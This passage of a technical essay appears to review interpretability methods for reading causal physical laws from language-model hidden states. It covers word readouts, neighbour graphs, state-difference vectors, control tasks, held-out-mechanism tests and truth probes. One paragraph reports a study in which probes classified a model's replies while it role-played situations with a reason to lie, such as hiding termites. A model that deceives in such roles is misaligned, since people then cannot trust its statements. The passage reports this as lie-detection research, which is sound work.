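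In the second part of the experiment, Buehler took sets of words from the readouts, removed the target words, and had the mechanism family behind each set identified blind. The target words had to be removed because a word like "diffusion" would give away the answer. Nine of the ten identifications were right. Someone guessing independently among ten names each time would have had about a one in 110 million chance of getting at least nine right, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The success rate itself is uncertain because there were only ten families, and its 95% interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

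It is harder to judge whether the model did anything impressive. Buehler does not specify in his abstract who or what made the identifications, how many options there were, or which layers the words came from. More importantly, a description of diffusion is likely to mention atoms, vacancies and heat. If the hidden state merely retained those words, most engineers could name the mechanism from the resulting list. The natural control would be to give the identifier a few words from the description, again without the target, and check whether identification is more accurate with the readouts. Buehler mentions no such comparison for this experiment.

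Even so, the result is useful evidence that the tools can work on small models. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and left open whether smaller ones have similarly rich readable content. Buehler's lists were informative enough to identify mechanisms in a small open model.

But identifying a mechanism does not reveal the sign of a law, even if the list contains "higher" alongside "grain" and "strength". "Higher" could come from the correct belief that finer grains give higher strength at room temperature, or from the mistaken belief that coarser grains do.

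Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation when they describe the readout as a "bag of concepts". If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, an observer learns that the model is representing those concepts, but not how it connects them. A law is such a connection, since it specifies which quantity responds to which and with what sign. A better word list might make the topic clearer but still not show the connection.

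### Seventy-two prompts and a neighbour graph

In his next experiment, Buehler examined the geometry of the hidden states rather than words. On a separate benchmark of 72 prompts, he found that states from prompts about the same mechanism tended to lie close together, in what he called "mechanism-specific hidden-state neighborhoods". An audit of the neighbour graph showed that numerical comparison explained this pattern as well as physical organisation did.

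A neighbour graph links each hidden state to the few states nearest to it. To build one for 72 prompts, the researcher measures all 2,556 distances between pairs of states. The graph avoids a problem with two-dimensional plots, which can place distant states side by side because they flatten thousands of dimensions into two. The researcher then labels every prompt with some property and counts how many links join prompts with the same label.

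For example, eight prompts could cover two mechanisms, with a rising and a falling input for each, in two wordings. If each prompt's hidden state is linked to its three nearest neighbours, the nearest will probably be the same question in the other wording. If the distances between states depend mostly on mechanism, the next two will be the prompts about the same mechanism with the opposite change. All the links then join prompts about the same mechanism, but only a third join prompts with the same stated change. If the distances depend mostly on the number comparison, these shares are reversed. Random links would give 43% for either property, because three of the other seven prompts share it.

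The example works because mechanism and stated change vary independently. If every diffusion prompt had a rising temperature and every grain prompt a falling diameter, the two labels would divide the prompts identically, so no analysis of the graph could tell which one explained the links. An audit checks for this problem by applying a rival label to the same links and comparing the counts.

A statistical test against chance would not have caught it. Suppose that 36 of the 72 prompts have a rising output and 36 a falling one, and 90% of the links join prompts with the same outcome. Random labels would give about 49%, so the result would look highly significant. But the test can only rule out the hypothesis that the geometry has no relevant structure, and the rival explanation is that it has a *different* structure.

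Graphs like this one are also particularly vulnerable because two prompts about the same directional law share an orientation, so their physical outcomes match exactly when their stated changes do. For a link between them, "same outcome" and "same number comparison" are therefore the same property. Adding inverse laws to the benchmark doesn't help if the links stay within each law, as they mostly would if the states clustered by mechanism.

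Links between laws of opposite orientation can separate the two explanations. In a prompt about warming a steel bar and one about refining its grains, the output rises, but the input rises in the first and falls in the second. If the states for these prompts were close together and far from those for cooling and coarsening, that would favour the outcome explanation over the comparison explanation. Neutral laws also help because their outcome stays the same when the stated change varies.

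Buehler's abstract does not describe how his audit worked, so it is only a guess that links within single laws produced the tie. The audit removed a piece of evidence for physical organisation but provided no evidence against it, so the model may still represent the physics. In response, Buehler compared matched states that differ only in the stated change. Other researchers may be able to examine the tie themselves, because his MIT laboratory, LAMM, lists a dataset of about 3,050 rows of prompts among its releases.

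In the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the part of a hidden state that a small number of lens words can reconstruct never accounted for more than 10% of the variation between states. If Gemma is similar, the distances in a neighbour graph mostly reflect things that the word lists leave out, possibly including numbers, sentence structure and a token's position in the text. This could explain why the geometry was misleading even though the word lists succeeded.

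### How models encode the size of numbers

Number comparison can explain a pattern in the hidden states only if the states contain information about numbers. Several studies have found this information, although they disagree somewhat about its form.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, studied facts such as a person's year of birth. They found directions in the hidden states that encode these values monotonically, meaning that larger values lie further along, though not necessarily at equal intervals. Moving the hidden state for Karl Popper further along such a direction made the model give later and later birth years. The prompt doesn't have to include the year, since the model can recall it from the name. Replacing "from 10 to 40 micrometres" with "from fine to coarse" in a physics prompt may therefore not remove the model's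 internal representation of size.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the observation that models doing arithmetic often get individual digits wrong, so an answer can be off by 100 and still end in the right digit. If a model stored a number as a single quantity, its errors should fall close to the right answer. Their probes recovered each digit of a number from a separate circle, on which the digits 0 to 9 are evenly spaced, with 9 next to 0. This arrangement is awkward for comparisons, because a linear probe that reads position along any single axis of the circle can put at most six consecutive digits in the right order before the circle turns back.

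Both findings are consistent with a model representing numbers on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted the hidden states for a number a using a itself and pairs of waves, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The term in a increases with the size of the number, while the waves of period 10 depend only on its last digit. On this account, 12 and 42 are far apart along the spring but at the same angle in the period-10 coil, so probes for size and for the last digit could both succeed on the same hidden state.

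An example from Gurnee and colleagues shows a similar mixture in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked it to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the Jacobian lens returned "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". The numbers 39, 41 and 43 are close to 40 in size, while "thirty" and "fifty" differ from it by one in the tens digit. One readout can't establish which code the model uses, but it shows that a number can be readable even if it appears in neither the prompt nor the output.

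### How a number code passes for physics

If a direction w tracks the size of a number, the model can compare two numbers by moving information about the first to the position of the second and subtracting. The difference along w is positive for a change from 10 to 40 and negative for a change from 40 to 10. Later layers can store this sign in a single direction that means "the second number is larger".

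A linear probe could easily read such a direction, and it would work on mechanisms absent from its training data, since 40 is larger than 10 whether the numbers describe kelvins or micrometres. On direct laws, reversing the direction could also reverse the model's answer in the physically correct way. The direction would be a general and useful representation of the stated change, but not of the law.

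A network that groups hidden states by the size of the numbers in the prompt can also appear to group them by mechanism. Diffusion prompts tend to contain temperatures of several hundred kelvins or more, while grain-size prompts tend to contain diameters of tens of micrometres. Using the same pairs of numbers for every mechanism, where the physics allows, would show whether the states still group by mechanism.

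### Control tasks and unused information

A probe can succeed because the hidden state makes a property easy to read, or because the probe is flexible enough to memorise the answers. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe on those labels as well as on the real ones. The random labels have no meaning, so a probe can only learn them by memorising which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

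For physical laws, the equivalent is to give each law a random orientation, keep it fixed across all prompts about that law, and fit a second probe to those orientations. Suppose a probe scores 95% on the true orientations and 90% on the random ones, both on fresh prompts about familiar laws. Its selectivity is only five points, and most of its success could come from memorising which sign goes with terms such as "grain size". A probe that scores 92% and 55% is slightly less accurate but much more informative. When Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech, a linear probe was about as accurate as a more complex one and much more selective.

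Control tasks guard against probes powerful enough to memorise their labels, and so does testing on laws kept out of the fitting. Neither method rules out that a probe is reading a number comparison, because the comparison is a real feature of the hidden state. Rival labels help guard against reading the wrong property in this way.

Neither precaution shows that the model *uses* what the probe reads. Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for a concept into a part that a few lens directions could reconstruct, which carried a median of only 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and used one part or the other to swap in a different item. Swapping the small part moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder scaled to the same strength. Most of what distinguished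 the concept in the hidden state therefore had little effect on which item the model named, though it might well have affected other behaviour.

The opposite error is also possible, because a model can use information that never appears in its word readouts. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in the past tense and asked it to predict the next word. The model respected the tense, but "past" did not appear among the lens's top words anywhere in the passage. When they instead asked about the timing of the events in the same passage, "past" did appear. The same could be true of an orientation. A model might apply an inverse law to grain size without "inverse" appearing in any readout, particularly if it is prompted for the strength rather than the relationship.

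## Reading a law from the change between two hidden states

Because number comparison could explain the groupings in his 72-prompt benchmark, Buehler turned to pairs of prompts that were identical except for the direction of the physical input. The state change is the difference between the hidden states that the two prompts produce:

Δ = h(input rises) − h(input falls)

Both hidden states come from the same layer and the same place in the prompt. In the matched pair about grain diameter, for example, a researcher could take both at the final question mark. Δ would then measure how the edit changed what the model had computed by that point.

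### What cancels and what remains

Subtracting one hidden state from the other removes whatever they share. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means the same direction. Their difference, (0, 2), contains only what the edit changed.

Shared components can be this large in real models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging the vectors of all tokens gave a similarity of about 1.000 for almost any two words, because a single early token dominated the average regardless of content. The paper left that token out, but subtracting one hidden state from the other also removes a component that is the same in both.

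The topic and format of a prompt should mostly cancel too. Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, uses a formula that makes this precise. Shu varies two properties of a prompt independently and splits the resulting vector into an average, an effect of each property, and an interaction that depends on the combination. With the stated change s and the law orientation o as the two properties, the formula becomes

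h = μ + sA + oB + soI.

Here μ is the average, A is the effect of the stated change, B is the effect of the orientation and I is the interaction. Setting s to +1 and then to −1 and subtracting gives

Δ = 2A + 2oI.

Subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels the average μ and the orientation's separate effect B. The state change is then n + o × r, where n = 2A and r = 2I. The vector n is the number effect, which is the model's response to the edit itself, such as 40 coming after 10 instead of before it. The contribution of the vector r reverses between direct and inverse laws.

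Since s × o is the physical outcome, r comes from the part of each hidden state that tracks the outcome. Subtracting one state from the other therefore adds no information. If m is the average of the two hidden states in a pair, the state for the rising input is m + Δ/2 and the state for the falling input is m − Δ/2, so subtracting m from a single state leaves Δ/2 or −Δ/2. The state change is useful because it removes m, which differs from law to law and may be much larger than the part of interest.

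The cancellation is imperfect because networks are not linear. A prompt's topic can change how the model processes the edit, so n and r may differ between laws. A nonzero r also doesn't guarantee that the model has computed an outcome, because the slight tilt that produced the probe's misleading result in the earlier example would remain after the subtraction and look just like r.

The researcher also has to read the hidden state at a token that comes after both the numbers and the law. In models of this kind, as Shu notes, the hidden state at a token can depend only on that token and those before it. If a prompt gives the numbers before the law, the hidden state at the last number can't reflect the law, and r must be zero there.

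The layer can matter just as much. Shu gave three small models prompts such as "Lina is red and Niko is blue" and varied the two colours. Here the interaction is whether the colours match. Shu measured the interaction's share of the combined squared length of A, B and I in the outputs of the attention layers, which move information between tokens. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this share rose from 22% at a shallow layer to 82% at a middle one. At the middle layer, the change caused by editing one person's colour pointed in nearly opposite directions depending on the other person's colour, with a cosine of −0.82. In a grammar task, the corresponding cosine was +0.79, and the interaction's share stayed below 10% at every layer Shu sampled. The proportions of r and n in a state change therefore depend on both the layer and the task.

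### A toy case with two numbers

An invented example shows why the number effect can mislead. Suppose a model has only two numbers in each hidden state. Let n = (2, 0) and r = (0, 1). The researcher scores each state change along a reading axis of (0.6, 0.8) by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results.

| Law | State change | Score | Score minus neutral score |
|---|---|---|---|
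| Direct | (2, 1) | 2.0 | +0.8 |
| Neutral | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 0 |
| Inverse | (2, −1) | 0.4 | −0.8 |

The scores are in the right order, but all of them are positive because the number effect adds 1.2 to each. Classifying positive scores as direct and negative ones as inverse would label every law direct, which is right for only half of the directional laws in a balanced set. A neutral law's score reflects only the number effect, because its outcome does not respond to the input, so subtracting the neutral score from the others gives them the right signs.

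Ordering laws and orienting them are therefore different results, and a method can also orient laws correctly but order them incorrectly. If direct laws scored +1, inverse laws −1 and neutral laws +3, every directional law would have the right sign, but the neutral laws would score above the direct ones, so the readout would be picking up something besides orientation.

Subtracting the average score of all the laws works as a correction in a balanced set, where the average is also 1.2. But if 80% of the laws are direct and 20% are inverse, the average is 1.68. Subtracting it would give direct laws a score of +0.32 and neutral laws −0.48, so a neutral law would appear to be inverse.

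Even a neutral score is a good baseline only if the number effect is about the same for every law. Suppose one inverse law involves a much wider range of numbers, which doubles its number effect to (4, 0). Its state change is then (4, −1), and its score is 1.6. After the researcher subtracts the baseline of 1.2, the law scores +0.4 and looks direct.

The safest baseline is a neutral law with the same input and numbers, such as the one for the elastic modulus of the steel rod in the earlier example, which doesn't depend on the rod's length. The researcher can subtract the state change for elastic modulus from the state changes for total stretch and stiffness. This should largely cancel the effect of "10 to 40 mm" alone, provided that the model treats those numbers similarly in all three prompts.

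### Sixty laws and one error

Buehler tested 60 relations, 40 directional and 20 neutral. He calls them "frozen", presumably because he fixed them before scoring. He reports that the state changes put direct, neutral and inverse laws in the right order and gave 39 of the 40 directional laws the correct orientation. Lexical controls scored near chance.

This is much better evidence than the neighbour graph. If the state changes reflected only a comparison of the numbers, no threshold on the score could separate direct laws from inverse ones. So at least part of the model's response to the edit must depend on the law, or on something in the prompts that correlates with it.

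The ordering result is harder to interpret because Buehler's abstract does not specify what it means. It could mean that almost every direct law scored above almost every neutral one, which would be impressive, or only that the three group averages were in the right order, which would happen by chance one time in six.

A more serious gap is that the abstract does not give the reading axis, the layer, or the laws on which Buehler fitted the axis, if he fitted one. The score of 39 out of 40 could mean quite different things depending on the method:

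- If he fitted the axis on the same laws that he scored, the result would mean little, because a linear rule could have memorised all 40 labels.
- If he fitted it on other laws, or left out each law in turn, the result would be strong evidence that the sign has a similar form across many relations.
- If he built it from vocabulary, for example by subtracting the model's output vector for "lower" from the one for "higher", he could not have overfitted it. But the score might then reveal little more than which answer the model was about to give.

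The lexical controls are some evidence against overfitting. If Buehler used the same fitting procedure for them, an axis flexible enough to memorise the labels should have done well on the controls too. He doesn't describe the controls in the abstract, so this is only a reason to lean against overfitting as the explanation.

The layer matters because a model that answers both prompts correctly must eventually represent the two answers differently. For a direct law, changing the input from falling to rising changes the answer from "lower" to "higher", and for an inverse law it does the opposite. So near the end of the network, the state change could show whether nearly every law is direct or inverse only because the model was about to answer correctly. Buehler recorded the states without answer options, which rules out the option letters as an explanation, but the states could still reflect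 a tendency towards "higher" or "lower". The same score from a layer well before the answer forms would be more informative.

It would also help to know what the model would have answered for the one law that came out wrong. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), which studies how linearly models represent relations, scores its probes against both the true labels and the model's own most likely tokens. The same comparison here would show whether the readout failed on that law or the model had misjudged it.

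Luck does not plausibly explain the score, because guessing would get at least 39 of 40 right only about once in 27 billion attempts. If we treat the laws as independent, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the proportion correct is roughly 87% to 99.6%.

The independence assumption is doubtful, however, because the prompts probably share templates and several laws may describe similar physics. If the 40 laws were equivalent to only ten independent ones, the interval would run from about 69% to 99.9%. That is still well above chance, but it includes 75% accuracy, which would mean getting one law in four wrong.

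An axis found in hidden states can depend heavily on shared wording. Shu fixed an axis that tracked whether two people had matching colours, then tested it on prompts in which different words stood for the same category. Shu first subtracted the average of each complete group of prompts, much as the state change removes the average of a pair. The axis separated matching from non-matching cases with 50% accuracy in GPT-2 Small, 58% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 64% in Llama-3.2-1B, where chance is 50%. Buehler's result could depend less on wording, but a convincing check would require rewriting all 60 laws in new words while keeping the axis fixed.

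Finally, Buehler asked whether the change in the hidden state followed the "supplied" law, so the model had to apply the law but did not have to recall that larger grains weaken a metal. The difficulty of the task depends on how he supplied the law. The model has to infer that strength σ falls as grain size d grows if it is given σ = σ₀ + k/√d, but if it is given "strength decreases with grain size", it only has to combine "decreases" with the direction of the edit.

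Using information from the prompt and using information from memory are different processes that can compete. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) found that directions in the model's activations learned to control this choice on one task had much weaker effects on another. A good score on laws supplied in the prompt is therefore little evidence of how well the model uses laws it has to recall.

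### Earlier uses of differences between states

Researchers compared hidden states from paired prompts well before Buehler's study. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search to find out what a model treats as true without using labels. They took questions such as "Are cats mammals?", completed each one with "Yes" and with "No", and recorded both hidden states. They trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to about 1, while penalizing it for giving both 50%.

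The most obvious difference between the two prompts is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which carries no information about cats. Burns and colleagues therefore subtracted the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state, did the same for the "No" states, and rescaled the results. In the toy case's notation, n is the word edit and r is truth. Before the rescaling, their correction is equivalent to subtracting the average change, so it would have the same weakness in an unbalanced set.

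*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) later raised a further problem, which is that the predictor learns the contrast between the activations, not which class is which. A probe can therefore separate true answers from false ones without revealing which end of the axis is "true", which resembles the gap between ordering and orienting. The paper also reports evidence that much of the method's performance comes from the paired prompts and that requiring consistent probabilities may matter little.

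Removing the effect of the word edit also doesn't guarantee that the largest remaining difference between the hidden states is truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) splits the contrast into a knowledge direction and a difference between the templates, and warns that another prominent feature may remain. It tries to remove such features by grouping similar examples and correcting each group separately. For physical laws, this would mean correcting for the number effect separately among prompts with similar units, numbers and wording. Buehler has an advantage over unsupervised methods because his laws are labelled, so he can check the sign of each score directly.

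*Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) extended the method from yes-or-no questions to ranking items. *Representation Engineering* (2023) built a broader programme for understanding and controlling models around representations and the "transformations between them".

Work on function vectors applies a related idea to tasks. When a prompt contains several examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite, parts of the network carry a summary of the task. Researchers can average that summary across prompts and add it to the hidden state for a prompt without examples, which can make the model perform the task. A function vector is usually an average rather than a difference, but a closely related method in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) takes the hidden state for a word that follows other examples of a concept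 and subtracts the state for the same word on its own.

The resulting vector could contain the concept or just a blend of the example words. To test this, the paper tries to predict the vector from the average of the examples' representations without context, and compares the predictions with a baseline that shuffles the pairings. A similar check would suit physical laws. If the separate words of the prompt predicted a state change just as well, there would be little reason to think the model had combined the law with the stated change.

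Another doubt is whether a single difference vector is enough to capture a relation. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez et al., 2023) studies facts such as who runs a company. It approximates how GPT-J gets from a subject's hidden state v to the answer with a linear map, Wv + b, where W is a matrix and b a fixed vector. A simpler version that adds the same vector to every subject, as if the step from France to Paris were the same as the step from Italy to Rome, performed poorly, so the matrix was necessary. For some relations, even the full map failed. On company chief executives, no method matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the executives of 69 companies when asked.

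Follow-up studies have refined the maps. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that for some relations, such as those between forms of a word, multiplying by an averaged Jacobian matrix worked nearly as well without the added vector. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) learned the maps with a separate function instead of calculating them from the model's Jacobian. These relations connect one thing to another, while a law's orientation has only a sign, so a single vector could be enough for orientation even if it fails for facts. But the formula n + o × r assumes that r is the same for every law, and fixed vectors have failed elsewhere, which is a reason to test that assumption.

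*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) questioned what successful decoding reveals. A Jacobian lens fitted with a neutral prompt that omitted the relation ranked the model's answer highly for exactly those relations that the linear maps reproduced well. The paper's preferred explanation is that some subjects readily evoke the answer, so "France" might evoke "Paris" whether or not the prompt asks for a capital.

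The model might similarly associate "larger grains" with "weaker" whether or not the prompt supplies the Hall–Petch relation. Buehler's paired prompts don't by themselves rule this out, because both concern the same material and the edit changes whether the grains get larger or smaller. Deleting the law from both prompts would be a simple control. If the state change stayed the same, the model would not need the supplied law to produce it.

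A single reading axis might also miss a structure that different mechanisms share. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studied relations between broader and narrower concepts in five domains and four models. The models encoded this information in largely different sets of directions for each domain, but its structure was very similar across domains. If models represent laws in the same way, an axis fitted on diffusion could fail on grain size even if direct and inverse laws were arranged similarly in both.

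## Testing a probe on mechanisms it was not trained on

A probe can get the direction of dozens of causal laws right and still fail on a mechanism it was not trained on. To test whether it generalizes across mechanisms, a researcher trains it on some mechanisms, freezes it, and scores it on one that was left out. With ten mechanisms, the researcher repeats this ten times, leaving out a different one each time.

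The researcher has to freeze the layer, the token position and the threshold as well as the axis before testing on the left-out laws. The layer is the easiest to get wrong, because researchers may be tempted to try every layer and report the one that scores best on those laws. If a probe detects nothing relevant at any of 30 layers, and the layers are independent, its best score on 40 laws will still average about 66%. Choosing the layer using only the fitting mechanisms avoids this inflation.

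### Why whole mechanisms have to stay out

A model could store orientation separately for each of ten mechanisms, along ten perpendicular directions. In diffusion prompts, a direct law would add the vector e₁ to the hidden state and an inverse law would subtract it. In prompts about grain boundaries, the vector would be e₂, and so on. A probe with the weights e₁ + e₂ + … + e₁₀ would then give +1 to every direct law and −1 to every inverse one, classifying them all correctly even though the model represents nothing that the mechanisms have in common.

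If the researcher splits the prompts at random, the training set includes every mechanism and this probe scores 100% on the test set. The probe still passes if the researcher holds out individual laws, because it can learn e₂ from the remaining laws about grain boundaries. It fails only when the researcher holds out all the laws about grain boundaries. Its weights then have no e₂ component, so it outputs zero for each of those laws and performs at chance.

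Shared wording also leaks information about held-out laws. If a probe learns from the law for diffusivity to link "activation energy" with inverse laws, it will also be right about how activation energy affects the distance atoms travel in an hour, even if the researcher held that law out of training.

Deciding where one mechanism ends takes some judgement. Creep at high temperatures often proceeds by diffusion, so a researcher who leaves out diffusion should probably leave out that kind of creep too. Some words, such as "temperature", occur under many mechanisms, so no grouping can isolate them. A text-only classifier should therefore go through the same ten rounds as the probe, to measure how well the shared vocabulary alone predicts the answer.

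Error bars should also treat each mechanism, rather than each prompt, as one data point. Suppose each of the ten mechanisms has 64 prompts, and the frozen probe gets 95% right on eight mechanisms and 20% on the other two, for an average of 80%. Treating the 640 prompts as independent gives a 95% margin of about 3 percentage points, while treating the ten scores as the data gives about 23. The wider margin is the relevant one because the researcher wants to know how the probe would do on an eleventh mechanism, which depends mostly on what share of mechanisms it fails on. Even this margin is somewhat too narrow, because any two of the ten probes were trained on eight of the same mechanisms.

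Reporting the ten scores separately is also useful, because the probe works well on most mechanisms but gets the sign backwards on two. A probe that was slightly unreliable on every mechanism could have the same 80% average. Buehler oriented 39 of 40 directional laws correctly, but his abstract doesn't give scores by mechanism, so it doesn't show whether accuracy varied between them.

### Measuring whether a direction is shared

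*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defines "cross-condition generalisation performance" as a decoder's accuracy under conditions absent from its training, averaged over the possible ways of choosing the training conditions. For physical laws, the conditions are mechanisms and the property being decoded is orientation.

They recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images switched without warning between two sets, called contexts, so the monkey had to keep track of which context was in force. In the second or so after an image appeared, a linear decoder identified the context from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex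 with an accuracy of about 0.9. Its accuracy was at chance on conditions left out of its training, because the neurons represented the context in a form that differed from one condition to the next.

Shared coding might also matter for behaviour, but the evidence is not strong. On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition performance for context was significantly lower, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not fall significantly. But in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex the two drops were almost the same size (0.069 and 0.063), and the second was not significant because its estimate was about three times as uncertain. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the two measures behave differently.

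Bernardi and colleagues got a cleaner result from a small artificial network, which they trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. A linear decoder could read nearly all of these divisions almost perfectly from the last hidden layer, including meaningless ones, so an ordinary probe could not have picked out the two that the network had learned to report. Those two were the only ones for which the decoder generalised across digits significantly better than chance.

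The second measure is the parallelism score, which compares coding directions. For mechanism i, the coding direction vᵢ is the average hidden state for direct laws minus the average for inverse laws. The score for two mechanisms is the cosine of the angle between their directions:

cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (|vᵢ| |vⱼ|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Calculating it requires both direct and inverse laws within each mechanism. For example, diffusivity increases with temperature and decreases with activation energy.

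A small example shows how orientation can be readable in every mechanism while no single direction serves all of them. Take hidden states with two numbers each, in which a direct law moves the state by v and an inverse law by −v, where v is:

- (1, 0) for diffusion
- (−0.5, 0.87) for thermal expansion
- (−0.5, −0.87) for grain-boundary strengthening

A probe along a mechanism's own v classifies every law in that mechanism correctly. But the three vectors add up to zero, so for any weights w the three scores w·v also add up to zero and can't all be positive. A probe with the weights (0.5, 0.87), which suits the first two mechanisms, scores direct laws at about +0.5 in both. It scores direct laws in the grain-boundary mechanism at −1, so it gets every law in that mechanism wrong. The cosine between each pair of directions is −0.5. With the ten perpendicular directions, the cosines would be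 zero, and accuracy on the held-out mechanism would be about 50% instead of 0%.

A probe usually generalises well between mechanisms whose directions are parallel, but its threshold can still fail. Suppose that along a shared axis direct and inverse laws sit at +1 and −1 for diffusion, and at +5 and +3 for grain boundaries. The parallelism score is 1, but a threshold of zero labels every law about grain boundaries direct. A low parallelism score may only reflect noise, since averages over a handful of prompts are imprecise and random errors in thousands of dimensions push cosines towards zero. To check, the researcher can split each mechanism's laws in half and compare the directions computed from the two halves. If these are no more parallel to each other than to another mechanism's direction, there are too few laws to tell whether the mechanisms differ.

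### Truth probes and the word "not"

The closest precedent for a held-out test of orientation is the search for a direction that separates true sentences from false ones. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports that a classifier from 2023 separated them well when the sentences were affirmative but failed when they contained "not". It also reports that a probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences about one topic generalised to other topics.

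In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) had found a possible reason. They plotted hidden states along the directions in which the states varied most. In Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true sentences of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for sentences of the form "x is smaller than y". In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the two directions were the same.

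A number comparison would produce the first pattern. If the most prominent feature is whether x exceeds y, it correlates with truth in the "larger" sentences and with falsehood in the "smaller" ones. Marks and Tegmark offer a general version of this explanation, in which a prominent feature correlates positively with truth in one set of sentences and negatively in another. Word association could have the same effect. The probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a sentence had a correlation of 0.85 with its truth for statements about which country a city is in, and −0.63 when those statements contained "not". However, the plots show only the most prominent directions, so the smaller model may also have represented truth, but less prominently.

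Bürger and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. Let τ be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. They approximate each hidden state as

h = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction that reverses with polarity.

To see the parallel with physical laws, let c be +1 if the sentence would be true without the "not", and −1 otherwise. Then τ = c × p, and since p × p = 1, τp = c. So t_P tracks whether the underlying claim is true, and t_G tracks whether the whole sentence is true.

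| Sentences | Physical laws |
|---|---|
| The claim without "not" is correct or incorrect (c) | The input rises or falls (s) |
| The sentence is affirmative or negated (p) | The law is direct or inverse (o) |
| The sentence is true or false (τ = c × p) | The output rises or falls (y = s × o) |

In affirmative sentences c and τ are equal, so a probe that uses the difference between the average true and false states points along t_G + t_P. In negated sentences, true and false states differ along t_G − t_P. How well the probe transfers depends on the product of the two:

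(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still ranks true sentences above false ones. If they are equally long, it can't distinguish true from false, and if t_P is longer, it ranks false sentences above true ones. Marks and Tegmark saw all three cases in a single model. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was first opposite to the direction for their negations, then at right angles to it, and finally aligned with it. We would expect this if t_G grew relative to t_P as the model processed the sentence.

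By the same algebra, a probe for the physical outcome will mix the outcome with the number comparison if it is trained only on direct laws. It can then fail on inverse laws even within a mechanism it was trained on. The training mechanisms therefore need to include both direct and inverse laws. Otherwise, the probe could fail on the held-out mechanism for reasons unrelated to the change of mechanism.

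Bürger and colleagues found that probes transferred well to new topics once they were fitted on both polarities. They used six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and left out each in turn. On the open model LLaMA3-8B, ordinary logistic regression averaged 94.6% accuracy on the left-out topic. Their own method, which uses t_G and a separate polarity direction, averaged 93.9%, and contrast-consistent search averaged 84.8%. The quoted uncertainty for logistic regression is only 0.7 points, but it comes from 20 fits to random samples of the training data, so it doesn't reflect how much the score would vary with a different choice of topics.

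After they removed t_G and t_P from the hidden states, a probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones, but it failed on other topics. Some feature of the hidden states evidently correlated with truth only for cities, and a probe that relied on it would score well on a random split.

A probe that does well on one held-out test can do worse on a harder one. When the model played roles in which it sometimes had a reason to lie, such as an estate agent selling a house with termites, the new method classified its unambiguous replies with 93.8% accuracy. Logistic regression had done equally well on unseen topics, but its accuracy here was only 79%. Similarly, a probe for physical laws might transfer between textbook mechanisms but fail on an engineer's description of a broken part.

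Bürger and colleagues found the same two directions in several families of models, including Google's Gemma, so a general direction for one abstract property is at least possible. Such a direction is probably harder to find for orientation, because every negated English sentence in their fitting data contained the word "not", while inverse laws share no such marker unless the prompt spells out the relationship.

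### Causal features and new conditions

When several probes do equally well on familiar prompts, it would help to know in advance which will transfer to new ones. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that play a causal role in a model's answers transfer better. They did this by trying to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a question correctly.

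The five tasks were working out which person a sentence refers to, judging whether a price falls between two bounds, recalling facts, answering exam questions and following instructions. For each task, Huang and colleagues fitted their methods on ordinary prompts and then ran two tests, each with a different irrelevant change, for ten tests in total. In the price task, for example, they changed the currency format in one test and added typing errors in the other.

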